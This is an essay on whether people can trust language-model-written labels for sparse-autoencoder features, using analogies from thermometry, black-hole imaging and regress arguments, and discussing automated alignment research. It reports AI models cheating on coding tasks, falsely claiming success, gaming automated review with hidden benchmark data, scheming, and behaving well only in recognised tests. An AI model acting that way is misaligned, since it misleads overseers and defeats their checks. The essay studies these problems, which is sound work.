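To find out which liquid was right at the halfway point, an experimenter would have needed to know the true temperature, which only a thermometer could measure. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. A scientist who wants to know a quantity *X* but can observe only *Y*, such as the height of a column of liquid, needs a rule *X* = *f*(*Y*), but can't test that rule without already knowing *X*. Labels raise a similar problem. Researchers can't learn how closely an explainer's words match what features represent unless they already know what some features mean.

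In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers by checking whether those of the same type agreed with one another. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. This didn't prove that air thermometers were correct, but it gave a reason to prefer them. Labels could be tested in a similar way by showing an explainer several different samples of one feature's examples and comparing the labels it writes. If the labels conflict, at least one of them is wrong or incomplete, but the explainer could also make the same mistake each time and produce labels that agree.

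Regnault's tests covered temperatures up to only about 340°C, according to the NYU notes. The potter Josiah Wedgwood had used the shrinkage of clay to measure hotter things, such as kilns. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang judges that each of their standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main support was their agreement with one another. That agreement was some evidence that they were right, because the methods relied on different physical effects and so were unlikely to share an error.

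Doboszewski and Elder cite the philosopher Ian Hacking's 1983 discussion of microscopes to argue that people can trust an instrument without understanding how it works. Biologists had used microscopes for about two centuries before Ernst Abbe explained, in the 1870s, how diffraction helps to form the image. One of Hacking's arguments for trusting microscopes uses a tiny metal grid. A technician draws a large version of the grid with a letter in each square, shrinks it photographically, and looks at the result under a microscope, which makes the letters visible again. Because people made the grid, they know what the microscope should show.

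The EHT is a closer match for the labelling chain because software produces much of what people see. The telescopes sample only a small part of the signal, so many very different images would fit the data. Imaging algorithms fill the gaps by making assumptions, such as that the image is smooth, and astronomers sometimes regard the algorithms as part of the telescope. The EHT team therefore ran several algorithms with many settings and trusted the features that the resulting images shared. The results strongly favoured a ring, but the positions of the bright spots on it varied with the method, so the team treated those positions as artefacts.

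Neural networks could speed up this work, and Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for trusting them:

1. The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers keep track of any bias that their choices introduce.
3. They test the network in a domain that other methods have already explored.
4. In new territory, the network's results agree with those of independent methods.

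They think nobody needs to examine the network's internal workings if the first three conditions are met in explored territory, or if the fourth is met beyond it. Their position is close to computational reliabilism, the view that a process can deserve trust because it reliably gives correct results.

PRIMO, one of the methods Doboszewski and Elder assess, has trouble meeting the fourth condition. It uses sparse dictionary learning, the same general approach as an SAE. It learned patterns from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes and used them to fill gaps in the EHT data for the galaxy M87, producing an image about twice as sharp as the original. But the black hole mass used in the simulations came partly from the original image, so agreement between the two images is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. Doboszewski and Elder also advise against relying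 on detail finer than the telescope can resolve, because that detail comes from the simulations and there is no independent way to check it.

An explainer can add detail in a similar way, as Llama did when it labelled the "tasks" feature of a randomised network as being about professional duties. The random weights had learned nothing about professions, so the detail must have come from the surrounding text or from Llama's training.

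### How labels differ from other readings

An explainer is a language model, like the model it helps to describe. There is some precedent for this, since early users of mercury thermometers had not worked out the laws of heat that the mercury obeyed, but a language model's errors are much less simple than a thermometer's. The subject model, explainer and scorer have usually learned from similar text, so they may share the same associations. If the explainer and scorer both connect deception with stories about liars, a feature that fires on such stories could receive the label "deception" and a high score for it. Researchers who look inside a model because they fear that models may mislead them also have some reason to worry about the explainer. The similarity is also useful, because a language model can recognise Korean, legal boilerplate and Python code, which few human readers could do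 alone.

Labels also differ from most readings because they are written in words, which can make them sound like explanations. "Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" sounds like a discovery about a model's inner life, whereas nobody would mistake "44 degrees" for an explanation of heat. A label can sound like this even when it is inaccurate, because the explainer's fluency comes from its training, not from the feature. The label about "Neuron 4" was unusual because a reader could see at once that something had gone wrong, which was not apparent from the label about professional tasks.

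The most serious difference is that there is often no independent way to check what the label describes. Doboszewski and Elder contrast their black hole cases with a search for asteroids in images from the Hubble Space Telescope. More than 11,000 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, and astronomers used the results to train a network that flagged 2,487 possible new ones. The astronomers checked these and confirmed 1,701. They did not need to know how the network worked, because an expert can look at the same picture and see the trail. Nobody can look at the numbers that make up a feature's direction and see that it means "*stop* after a negation".

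Researchers can check some of what a label implies directly, by observing where the feature fires and by intervening on it. They can test a few features without asking a language model to explain them. Bricken and colleagues, for example, could use a short program that recognises Arabic characters to test their Arabic feature. No program can do this for a feature such as "deception". People can read the examples and judge for themselves, but if they read the same excerpts as the explainer model, they may make the same mistake.

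Creel describes how scientists working on the Dark Energy Survey, which studies the expansion of the universe, ran the same calculation independently with two standard software packages. By comparing the results, they found coding errors that cosmologists had not noticed before. Two explainers from different companies are also separate pieces of software, but if one pipeline gives both the same excerpts, their agreement cannot reveal a fault in how the pipeline chose them.

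### Understanding the feature, the label and why the label is right

People who say that labels help them understand a model may mean any of three things. Understanding a **feature** means knowing what makes it fire and how later layers use it. Understanding a **label** means knowing what its words mean well enough to decide whether a new text fits. Understanding **why the label is right** means being able to explain what in the subject model makes the description true and how the labelling chain arrived at it.

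A wrong label is as easy to understand as a correct one, so understanding a label is no evidence that it is right. Almost anyone who reads English can understand the label "*stop* after a negation" and could use it to sort a hundred sentences. They still wouldn't know which of those sentences the feature would fire on, or whether it helps the model predict "anymore" or does something else.

Researchers can also know a good deal about a feature before it has a label. Dupre la Tour and Mossing knew that one of their features made models behave worse before they settled on the name "provocative". A researcher could even learn that a label is right without learning why. If "*stop* after a negation" predicted a feature's activations on millions of varied sentences, the researcher would have good reason to believe the label, but still might not know how the subject model detects a negation several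 words earlier or what led the explainer to notice the pattern.

An early thermometer user was in much the same position. They understood what "44 degrees" meant and could use it to tell whether one bath was warmer than another, without knowing what heat was or why alcohol expanded as it warmed. They could, however, also check the comparison by putting a hand in the water.

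## Whether a demand for understanding extends to the tools

People who wrongly trust a powerful AI system might not discover the mistake in time to do anything about it, whereas a bather who trusts a bad thermometer finds out within seconds and with little harm. One cautious response to this risk is a comprehension requirement, the rule that humans should not rely on an alignment solution unless they understand it. An alignment solution is a method for getting an AI system to behave as people intend, together with the reasons for thinking the method works.

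The rule has become more pressing because AI systems now produce such methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods that each reduce one known failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents are not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model, so any improvement has to come from the method. Starting them from experienced human researchers' ideas did not improve their results. The paper also describes how a method can cheat by secretly using benchmark data and still pass the automated review required before it runs. A person who understood such a method would notice the cheating.

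### Three strengths of the requirement

Suppose an agent proposes to penalise a model during training whenever feature 812 fires, because the feature's label is "concealing information from the user". People could understand this proposal at three levels.

| What people must understand | What that involves here |
|---|---|
| What the solution says | Which feature to watch, how large the penalty is and when it applies |
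| Why it works | Why the penalty would make the model more honest, instead of teaching it to conceal things without using feature 812 |
| Every tool used to check it | Why the explainer chose this label, why the scorer's predictions matched the feature, and how the model that graded the honesty tests reached its verdicts |

Any competent engineer could meet the weakest version of the demand, but it offers little protection, since people can follow a recipe for a useless medicine. Knowing why a solution works is closer to what a careful researcher would want before relying on it. The strictest version also requires understanding the tools, and nobody can currently meet it for a solution that depends on machine-written labels.

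### Why people might insist on understanding

Much of the best case for the requirement comes from a paper that does not endorse it, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper examines a plan in which AI agents take over more and more of the work of aligning their successors. Agent N and its human colleagues estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the probability is high enough, people deploy Agent N+1, and it joins the work on Agent N+2. The paper assumes that the agents are not sabotaging the research and examines what could still go wrong.

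It answers that the estimate could look convincing and be disastrously wrong. Some research tasks have no clear criteria for success, and people make systematic errors when they judge the results. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a model organism (a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw) reveals about a much more capable system.

Training on human approval makes an agent's errors harder to find. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 90. If training removes 80 of those 90 and none of the other ten, only 20 errors remain, but reviewers miss half of them instead of a tenth. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. They also cite developers' figures for impossible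 coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many errors like these fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues expect that to change as tasks become harder to verify.

Correct results can also lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that Agent N+1 is scheming, then reads ten papers that each halve the odds. The estimate falls to about 0.01% if the papers are independent, but only to about 5% if all ten rest on one shared assumption and so count as a single piece of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues expect more hidden overlap of this kind when the researchers are AI agents, because copies of one model share weights and training data.

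Some alignment solutions may rest on arguments that people cannot follow at all, perhaps because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or patterns learned from enormous amounts of data. Human reviewers would be unable to find mistakes in them. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, as they did with the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. But alignment researchers may not discover a mistake until they have deployed a misaligned system.

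These are good reasons not to trust a solution merely because reviewers approve of it. However, Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to perform such tasks reliably, not that humans must understand every solution. Their worries lead to the comprehension requirement only if we add that people who can't follow an argument can have no other good enough reason to accept its conclusion.

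Testing might seem to be that something else. If an agent invents a training method that nobody follows, people could train systems with it, test them, and keep the method if the systems pass. Some safety researchers argue that this saves less human thought than it appears to. They distinguish three arrangements:

- People write the overall safety method and AI systems fill in details, as when a language model labels the features of an SAE.
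- AI systems write the method, and people judge it only by test results.
- AI systems write the method, and people examine the method and the reasoning behind it.

They claim that judging by test results alone reduces to one of the other two. Anyone who accepts a method because its products passed needs a reason to think that an unsafe product would have failed. If the reason comes from studying what the agent did, that person is examining the method. If it comes from the design of the tests, the agent and the tests together form a safety scheme that people wrote, which needs the same scrutiny as any other.

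Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5's honeypot results, since good behaviour in a test that the model recognises may not carry over to other situations. The argument does not require people to know why the agent's method works. They could know only why their tests would catch a failure.

### Judging the work and judging the worker

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes output-focused from process-focused evaluation, a distinction that the demand that humans understand their tools tends to blur. Someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can read it and try to follow the physics, which is output-focused. They can also look at the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it, which is process-focused. Most real judgements mix the two. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed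 and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

The example supports examining the tools, since it shows that an output's worth can depend on what produced it. It gives less support to the idea that people must understand the tools completely. In another of Carlsmith's examples, an employer can catch innocent bugs in an employee's code but not bugs that the employee deliberately hides. The employer therefore needs to know whether the employee is likely to hide bugs, but can learn this without a theory of how the employee thinks.

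For AI systems, Carlsmith suggests studying how behaviour carries over from work that people can grade to work that they can't. If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence that the model will also do well on level 3. He warns that the method fails if the model is scheming and successfully manipulates the evidence. Tools for seeing what a model is trying to do would help with this problem, and feature labels are one attempt at such a tool.

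Evidence about the process matters most when the people judging the output can't evaluate it directly. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of untrained online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even with the task split into small parts and AI systems debating the difficult points for them. Human physicists might be in the same position with superhuman string theory. He is more optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and about research at the level of the best human experts, which he thinks is all that automation needs to reach at first. It could be reasonable to insist on knowing why a solution works for that research, but impossible to meet the same demand once AI research surpasses the best human experts.

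### The regress in four premises

Applied to the tools as well as to the solution, the comprehension requirement leads to this argument:

1. Humans may rely on an alignment solution only if they understand it.
2. For large models, that understanding comes through feature labels.
3. The labels come from models that nobody understands.
4. Whatever people need in order to satisfy the requirement must itself satisfy it.

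It follows that nobody ever satisfies the requirement. To understand why penalising feature 812 would work, people need the feature's label. An explainer wrote that label, so they must also understand the explainer, and that requires labels for the explainer's own features. Another model has to write those labels, and people must then understand that model too.

In *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Leblanc (2023) argues that people can't directly verify an explanation of an opaque model, so they must either trust it blindly or support it with further explanations that have the same problem. This is too pessimistic about labels, because anyone can observe whether a feature fires on the sentences its label describes, and that observation is not another explanation.

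Even if the argument succeeds, it only limits what people may rely on and does not show that any label is false. "Arabic script" is a correct label for a feature that fires on Arabic script, regardless of what wrote the label or whether anyone understands the writer. Understanding also remains useful. A researcher who sees why penalizing one feature might push concealment into other features can test for that, and the test is useful even though the explainer remains opaque.

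### Where the first three premises give way

People already break the rule in premise 1. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), developers still generally train, evaluate and monitor modern AI systems with techniques that do not depend on understanding how the systems work internally. A defender of the rule could reply that today's systems are weak enough for people to survive the mistakes, and that the rule is meant for later systems.

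It is also doubtful that understanding provides the safety people want from it. Leblanc notes that a model simple enough for a person to follow can still be unreliable, and says that interpretability yields "clarity, not a guarantee". *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) adds that a precise explanation of a model's inner workings is neither necessary nor sufficient to induce trust, though this leaves open whether people should trust the model. Premise 1 is most plausible as a default for cases where an error would be catastrophic and nobody could correct it, with exceptions where people have other strong evidence.

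Premise 2 is false as a general claim because much of the evidence about a model doesn't depend on feature labels. Bowkis and colleagues list honesty tests, experiments on model organisms and white-box probes as evidence. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, for example on 500 honest answers and 500 deceptive ones. Nobody has to name the direction it finds. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites Krishnan's objection that problems such as safety and fairness need not have a solution that looks like interpretability.

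The argument can survive if "feature labels" in premise 2 becomes "the outputs of models that nobody understands", since language models now write test scenarios, grade the answers and review code. The regress then applies to an honesty test graded by a language model, but not to one graded by people. Evidence without labels therefore avoids the regress only where people understand how they got it. Even then, someone has to judge what a probe's success on a thousand sorted answers implies about behaviour in the world, and Bowkis and colleagues think people judge such questions badly.

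Premise 3 is nearly true for current explainers, although people understand parts of the labelling chain. But a model doesn't have to write every label. If a solution depends on ten features, a few researchers could read the examples and name the features in an afternoon. The regress would then continue only if the researchers also had to understand how their own brains came up with the names.

### Whether the requirement applies to its own tools

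Premise 4 makes the argument endless because it applies the requirement to everything people use to meet it. The best reason to accept it is consistency. People who refuse to rely on an opaque solution because it might contain errors they can't see should be just as worried about relying on an opaque tool to check it. An explainer trained to please human readers could have the same faults that Bowkis and colleagues describe. If the tools were exempt, those faults might remain in the tools, where fewer people would look for them.

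However, understanding a feature may not require understanding the model that described it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* discusses the philosopher Bob Hale's distinction between explanations that are transmissive and those that are not. When someone explains why one thing has a property by citing another thing that also has it, the explanation is transmissive if the second thing's having the property is part of the explanation. For example, if a mathematician shows that a statement is necessarily true by deriving it from another necessary truth, the explanation is transmissive, because deriving it from something that merely happened to be true would not show that it was necessary.

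Understanding does not seem to pass from the tool to the label in this way. Once a researcher has confirmed that a label predicts where a feature fires, a full theory of the explainer that wrote it would add nothing to that knowledge. But if the explainer had written its labels at random, the researcher would have had no reason to believe this one before testing it. The label's credibility before testing therefore depends on the explainer's reliability, so premise 4 would be much more plausible if it required reliable tools instead of understood ones.

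Many everyday tools and helpers are opaque, but some are better counterexamples to premise 4 than others. Someone who wants the square root of 7,290 can press a key on a calculator and read 85.38. Few users know what procedure it runs, but they can check the answer by multiplying 85.38 by itself, which gives about 7,289.7, and the engineers who designed the calculator can explain every step. A defender of premise 4 could therefore accept the calculator by requiring only that somebody understands each tool, but an explainer would fail that requirement because no engineer can explain every step it takes.

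A **colleague's testimony** is harder to reconcile with premise 4. A biologist who tells a colleague that a culture is contaminated cannot say which events in her brain led her to that judgement, and neither can anyone else. If premise 4 applied to people, nobody could rely on a colleague or on their own reading of a proof. Exempting people requires a reason other than transparency. One reason, which Carlsmith points to, is that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is mostly trying to produce good work, and such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system. People can also question a colleague and hold her responsible for a false report. These are reasons to trust colleagues more than explainers, but none of them involves understanding how the colleague's brain works.

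A **translator** is the closest comparison to an explainer. Someone who can't read Hungarian could understand a fluent English translation of a Hungarian safety manual without being able to tell that the translator had left out a "not". They could still check the translation without understanding how translators think. They could ask another translator to turn the English back into Hungarian and compare the result with the original, much as a scorer tries to recover a feature's activations from its label. This would miss any mistake that both translators had learned from the same faulty dictionary. They could also follow the instructions and see whether the machine starts.

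The translator example shows that people can reasonably rely on an interpreter they don't understand. But someone who reads both languages can compare the manual with its translation, and for most features nobody can compare the feature with its label in the same way. The example therefore doesn't show that people already have enough evidence to rely on the model that writes the labels.

Premise 4 is therefore too strong. A better version would require people either to understand a tool or to have evidence of its reliability that does not depend on that tool. The demand for understanding could then end, though people would still need a lot of evidence.

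### An endless series

Someone who keeps premise 4 has to say what happens to the series of tools. Philosophers have faced the same problem about reasons for belief since antiquity. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, illustrate it with a man who believes there is a venomous snake under his bed because a neighbour told him that one had escaped. The neighbour heard it from the police, who heard it from the director of the zoo, who heard it from the curator of the reptile house. If every reason needs another reason, the chain either goes on forever, returns to an earlier link, or stops at something with no further support. These three options are known as Agrippa's trilemma.

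An endless series is not always a problem. Every whole number has a successor, for example, and this does no harm to arithmetic. Nolan (2001) argues in *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?* that regresses can be vicious for several different reasons, and that in some cases the judgment depends on an overall weighing of advantages and disadvantages. If the regress of labels means only that people can always ask one more question about one more model, it is harmless in practice, because they can stop when the answers no longer affect what they would do.

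The series is worse if each link has only what it receives from the next. In an analogy from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. Each loan explains how one person got the sugar, but nothing explains why there is any sugar in the chain. Similarly, each model in an endless series could support the one before it. Every label would then have support from a further model, but the series would look the same whether all the models were sound or all shared a fault.

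Probabilities can make an endless series less troubling. Suppose a label has probability α of being right if the model that checked it is sound, and β if it isn't. The same numbers apply to whether that model is sound, given the model that checked it, and so on up the chain. If *P*₀ is the probability that the label is right and *P*ₙ is the probability that the model *n* steps away is sound, then

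$$P_0 = \beta\left[1 + (\alpha-\beta) + \dots + (\alpha-\beta)^{n-1}\right] + (\alpha-\beta)^n P_n$$

With α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the last model in the chain soon has almost no influence on the result.

| Steps to the last model | *P*₀ if the last model is sound | *P*₀ if it is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Endless | 0.83 | 0.83 |

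Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect fading foundations and show that the vast majority of such probabilistic chains are benign. Even an endless chain can give a definite answer. But the answer depends on α and β, which are how often labels are right when the checker is sound and when it isn't. The values used here are invented, and real ones have to be measured because the chain cannot supply them. The formula also assumes that a fault affects the label only through the links in between, but models that share training data could all have the same fault.

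This result doesn't help the comprehension requirement if premise 4 is strict. On a strict reading, people understand the solution if and only if they understand the tools, so α = 1 and β = 0, and the formula reduces to *P*₀ = *P*ₙ for a chain of any length. *P*₀ then depends entirely on the last link, which an endless chain does not have. The regress is therefore vicious for people who demand complete understanding, though it may be harmless for people who want a well-founded degree of confidence.

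The succession of AI agents in the institute's paper resembles this series, but it starts with Agent 0, which the plan assumes is not scheming. Each agent then helps to assess the next, so a mistake in one assessment can still affect later ones. If each assessment had an independent 99% chance of being right, twenty in a row would all be right about 82% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that if Agent N+1 is going to do alignment research, the assessment must cover whether it is scheming and also estimate whether people will be able to judge its research well enough to assess the agent after it.

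### A circle

Two models could instead label each other's features. If both tend to make the same mistake, neither will detect it in the other's labels, so it will remain after every round.

Some philosophers defend a more sophisticated kind of mutual support, in which no single belief justifies another and the whole system is justified by how well its parts fit together. Labels could gain some support this way. If labels from several models fitted one another, the firing records and the effects of interventions, it would be surprising if they were all wrong. Most of that support would come from the records and interventions, which the models did not write, and agreement between the models alone would be weak evidence.

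### A stopping point

The remaining possibility is that people stop at something they trust without understanding it. Agrippa's followers argued that any such stopping point is arbitrary unless people can give a reason for it, and giving a reason means they haven't stopped.

The objection is weaker against a demand for understanding than against a demand for reasons. A person may have a good reason to rely on a tool without knowing how it works, such as a long record of correct answers. The series of things to understand ends there, though someone can still ask how good the record is. Proposed stopping points include tests with known answers and agreement between independent methods.

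*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) suggests that some stopping point of this kind will always be necessary. It models explanation as a search through networks of knowledge and finds limits even when both sides communicate perfectly and have the same interests. An explainer that knows more may find it harder to convey an insight, so a more capable labelling model would not necessarily be easier to understand. The result comes from a theoretical model, not from experiments with people and AI systems. If it is right, premise 4 sets a standard that nobody could meet, even with an honest and patient machine. But having to trust some explainer would not give people a reason to trust any particular one.

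## Whether checks can justify trust without understanding

A long record of correct labels might entitle people to believe an explainer's next label without knowing how the explainer produced it. Whether such a record can end the regress depends on how people obtained the record and whether it covers the features they care about.

### Reliability in place of understanding

Philosophers call this view reliabilism. In Alvin Goldman's version, developed in the 1970s, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes another good cup likely, unlike a lucky cup from a bad machine, and the drinker can know this without knowing how the machine works.

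Durán and Formanek adapt the idea to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. Scientists may believe a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, even though nobody can survey its steps. Goldman requires only that the process be reliable, whether or not anyone has grounds for thinking so, but Durán and Formanek also require scientists to be able to give reasons for trusting the methods they use to check a simulation. A simulation that starts from random numbers, for example, gives untrustworthy results if the random-number generator is faulty, however well the rest of the program runs. Trust therefore needs a chain of reliable processes, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

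The regress therefore remains, but it is less serious, because a series of checks on reliability can end in something a person can observe directly, such as the record of whether feature 812 fired on a given sentence. That record can be used to test only what the label implies about when the feature fires.

Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability, and labels meet some better than others. The strongest is verification and validation. Verification tests whether a program correctly computes what its designers intended, and validation tests whether its output matches the world. Labelling pipelines could do well on verification. A one-line test that rejected prompts with no activations would have prevented the label about "Neuron 4". Validation requires a measurement to compare the label with, which exists for when a feature fires but not for whether it "is about deception".

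Robustness analysis checks whether a result survives a change of model. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy, one that follows individual people and one that treats the country as a set of connected populations. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second infected 5% to 10% more of the population. Their agreement is good evidence because the models have different structures, and changing one model's settings would have been a weaker test. Two language models that label the same 40 excerpts differ from each other much less than the two epidemic models.

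The features themselves also vary between training runs. Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs repeatedly from different random starting points in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Between 44% and 68% of features, depending on the subject model, had a close match in another run. A label for a feature that never recurs can be accurate, but it describes one training run as much as it describes the subject model.

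The third source is a history of successes and failures. Labelling has a short history, and its parts keep changing, so GPT-4's record on neurons does not automatically apply to Llama on SAE features. Durán and Formanek consider the last source, expert knowledge, rather weak for most simulations because experts can be idiosyncratic. It is even weaker for labels, because nobody knows what layer 21 of a language model ought to contain in the way that epidemiologists know roughly what an epidemic should look like.

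*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh 2024) applies Durán's 2023 version of the theory to something closer to labels, the explanations that researchers construct for a model after training it. In this version, the evidence falls into three groups: the algorithm's technical soundness, its role in scientific practice, and its acceptance by scientific communities. I would give acceptance little weight here, since a check by hand found many faulty labels even from Delphi, the accepted standard.

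Oh also reports the serious objection that researchers in this field rarely have a true explanation to compare theirs with, and have repeatedly assumed a method was faithful, only to find it inadequate. Oh answers that an approximate explanation can still be worth using if it produces hypotheses that experiments confirm. That defence covers predictive models used in science and deliberately excludes generative ones, so it would need to be extended to cover labels.

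### Using labels to find things

Duede places more emphasis on the difference between a hypothesis and a finding. Duede argues that opacity is a problem when scientists present a network's output as a finding, but much less of a problem when they use the output only to decide where to look and justify what they find by other means.

In one of Duede's cases, mathematicians suspected that the geometry of a knot was related to an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, which suggested that a relation existed. They found that the predictions depended most on three inputs and wrote a conjecture using those. After counterexamples forced them to revise the conjecture, they proved the new version. The proof doesn't use the network, so it would be just as sound if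 the network had been right by accident.

In the other case, a neural network predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur. It scored 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory and 0.5 for guessing. Researchers compared its forecasts with known physical quantities and found three, previously thought irrelevant, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. They could then justify an improved theory on physical grounds.

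Safety researchers often use labels this way, as leads to check by intervention. But an idea has to be justified by a different method from the one that produced it, so asking a second language model to read the same excerpts doesn't justify a label. A report that no deception feature appeared isn't justified either, because it relies on the labels themselves. Overlooking something is also more serious in safety work than in Duede's cases, because an auditor who misses a feature may approve a dangerous model, while a mathematician who misses a conjecture only loses an opportunity.

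Duede is less optimistic about justification than Durán and Formanek are. Duede writes that a network's past accuracy is usually not enough to meet the standards of scientific disciplines, and that nobody has yet established another basis for calling its outputs reliable that doesn't appeal to its internal logic.

### Testing the labeller as a black box

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, thinks that testing can be enough. In this account, trust always concerns a contract, which specifies the data a model will face, the tasks it must perform and what counts as success. People gather "behaviour certificates", each of which pairs some evidence with a conclusion about how the model behaves. Trustworthiness is then a conditional probability:

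$$P(\text{the model fulfils the contract} \mid \text{behaviour certificates})$$

Anyone who can freely run a model on any data can collect evidence about any contract. Shen concludes that black-box access is enough to judge trustworthiness and that interpretability is not necessary. Interpretability is also not sufficient on most real problems. Someone who understood every weight of an explainer would still have to run it to learn how good its labels were.

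If this is right, people don't need to understand the explainer. They may not need the labels either, since they could test the subject model directly. Shen grants that interpretability can save data and help when people can't state the contract precisely, which fairly describes alignment. It can also create a second trust problem when nobody knows whether the explanations are reliable.

With an open explainer, people have all the access that Shen requires, but the contract is harder to supply. A program can score whether a label predicts where a feature fires on web text, but it can't score whether a label would reveal a deception feature unless someone already has deception features to test it on. Shen distinguishes two methods: estimating performance from samples of the contract data, which is better, and inferring it when no such samples are available. Developers of early medical models,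 for example, tested them on one hospital's data and wrongly concluded that they would work at another. A labeller tested only on common features is in much the same position.

### What people can learn from a sample

The simplest check is for people to draw labels at random, read text on which each feature does and doesn't fire, and count the mistakes. Suppose they examine 300 labels and find none wrong. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

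$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

If reviewers check a random sample of about 300 labels and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of all the labels are wrong. In a dictionary of a million features, about 10,000 labels could still be wrong. To lower that limit to 100, they would need to check about 30,000 labels and find no errors. At five minutes per label, this would take one person fifteen months of full-time work.

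The bound is looser if raters miss errors. If they notice only half of the wrong labels they see, a sample of 300 in which they find no errors shows only that the error rate is below about 2%. Checks of real samples have found problems, as the check of Delphi did with 19 of 50 labels. If those 50 are typical of their SAE, the true rate of problem labels there is probably between 26% and 52%.

Spot checks have the advantage of leaving the final judgement to a person. But the result is an average over the dictionary, so someone about to rely on a particular label can't tell from it whether that label is bad.

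### Features with planted meanings

Researchers can test an explainer against a known answer by choosing a neuron's meaning first. Bills and colleagues did this with "neuron puzzles", invented neurons whose meanings they had chosen. For a "don't stop" puzzle, someone would decide that the neuron fires on "stop" after a negation, assign activations to some text accordingly, and give the text to the explainer. If the explainer answers "the word *stop*", it is clearly wrong because the neuron's meaning was set in advance.

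These puzzles are the most direct test of whether an explainer can get from examples to the right description. A puzzle has no SAE behind it, so it can't show whether a dictionary contains the right features. Korznikov and colleagues tested that with artificial activations, and most of their SAEs failed. People also have to invent the puzzles, so the meanings will tend to be ones that are easy to put into words.

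Planting a behaviour in a real language model avoids some of these problems, but *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the interpretability of models with planted quirks depends strongly on the training method. A labeller that finds quirks planted by one method may therefore do worse on quirks planted by another, or on behaviour that nobody planted. The quirks concern topics such as Italian food and military submarines, and the SAE part of the study counts how many of a model's most active features have Neuronpedia labels relevant to its quirk. A language model that is given the quirk judges relevance, so it could be too lenient. It might accept "Mediterranean cooking" for the Italian food quirk, when an investigator who didn't know the quirk would have passed over that label.

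### Interventions with a result anyone can read

An intervention is a better stopping point if its result needs no interpretation. Delisle and Tan ran one that measured whether a model prefers "is" or "are". They took a sentence with a singular subject and copied in the activations of five features from a version with a plural subject. The test counted as a success only if this switched the model's preference from "is" to "are", and if copying the same features from a sentence in which only some other noun had changed left it unchanged. Both results can be checked by comparing two probabilities, so no language model has to judge them.

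The features were among the 50 whose removal most damaged the model's predictions. The success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and about 65% in Gemma 2 2B.

The failures stem from a few enormous values that account for most of the variation in many models' activations, nearly all of it along one direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction from many different combinations of features, and different training runs produce different combinations. The features in a combination also point partly in other directions, where they cancel one another. If one has a sideways component of +3 and another has −3, removing either leaves an error of 3 that the model would never normally encounter, and its predictions get worse. This damage reveals almost nothing about what the feature is for. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second training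 run.

When Delisle and Tan excluded features aligned with the dominant direction, the success rate rose to 9.0% in GPT-2, 31.9% in Pythia 1.4B and 4.2% in Qwen. The rate hardly changed in Gemma, where the problem is much milder. So a large effect is not enough, and the intervention also has to produce the specific change the label predicts and leave other things as they were. This is easy to arrange for grammar and much harder for "deception".

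### Measures that need no label

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) assess features without using labels. In their intruder test, a person or a language model reads five short excerpts and tries to pick the one on which a feature does not fire. The feature fires at a similar strength on the other four. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

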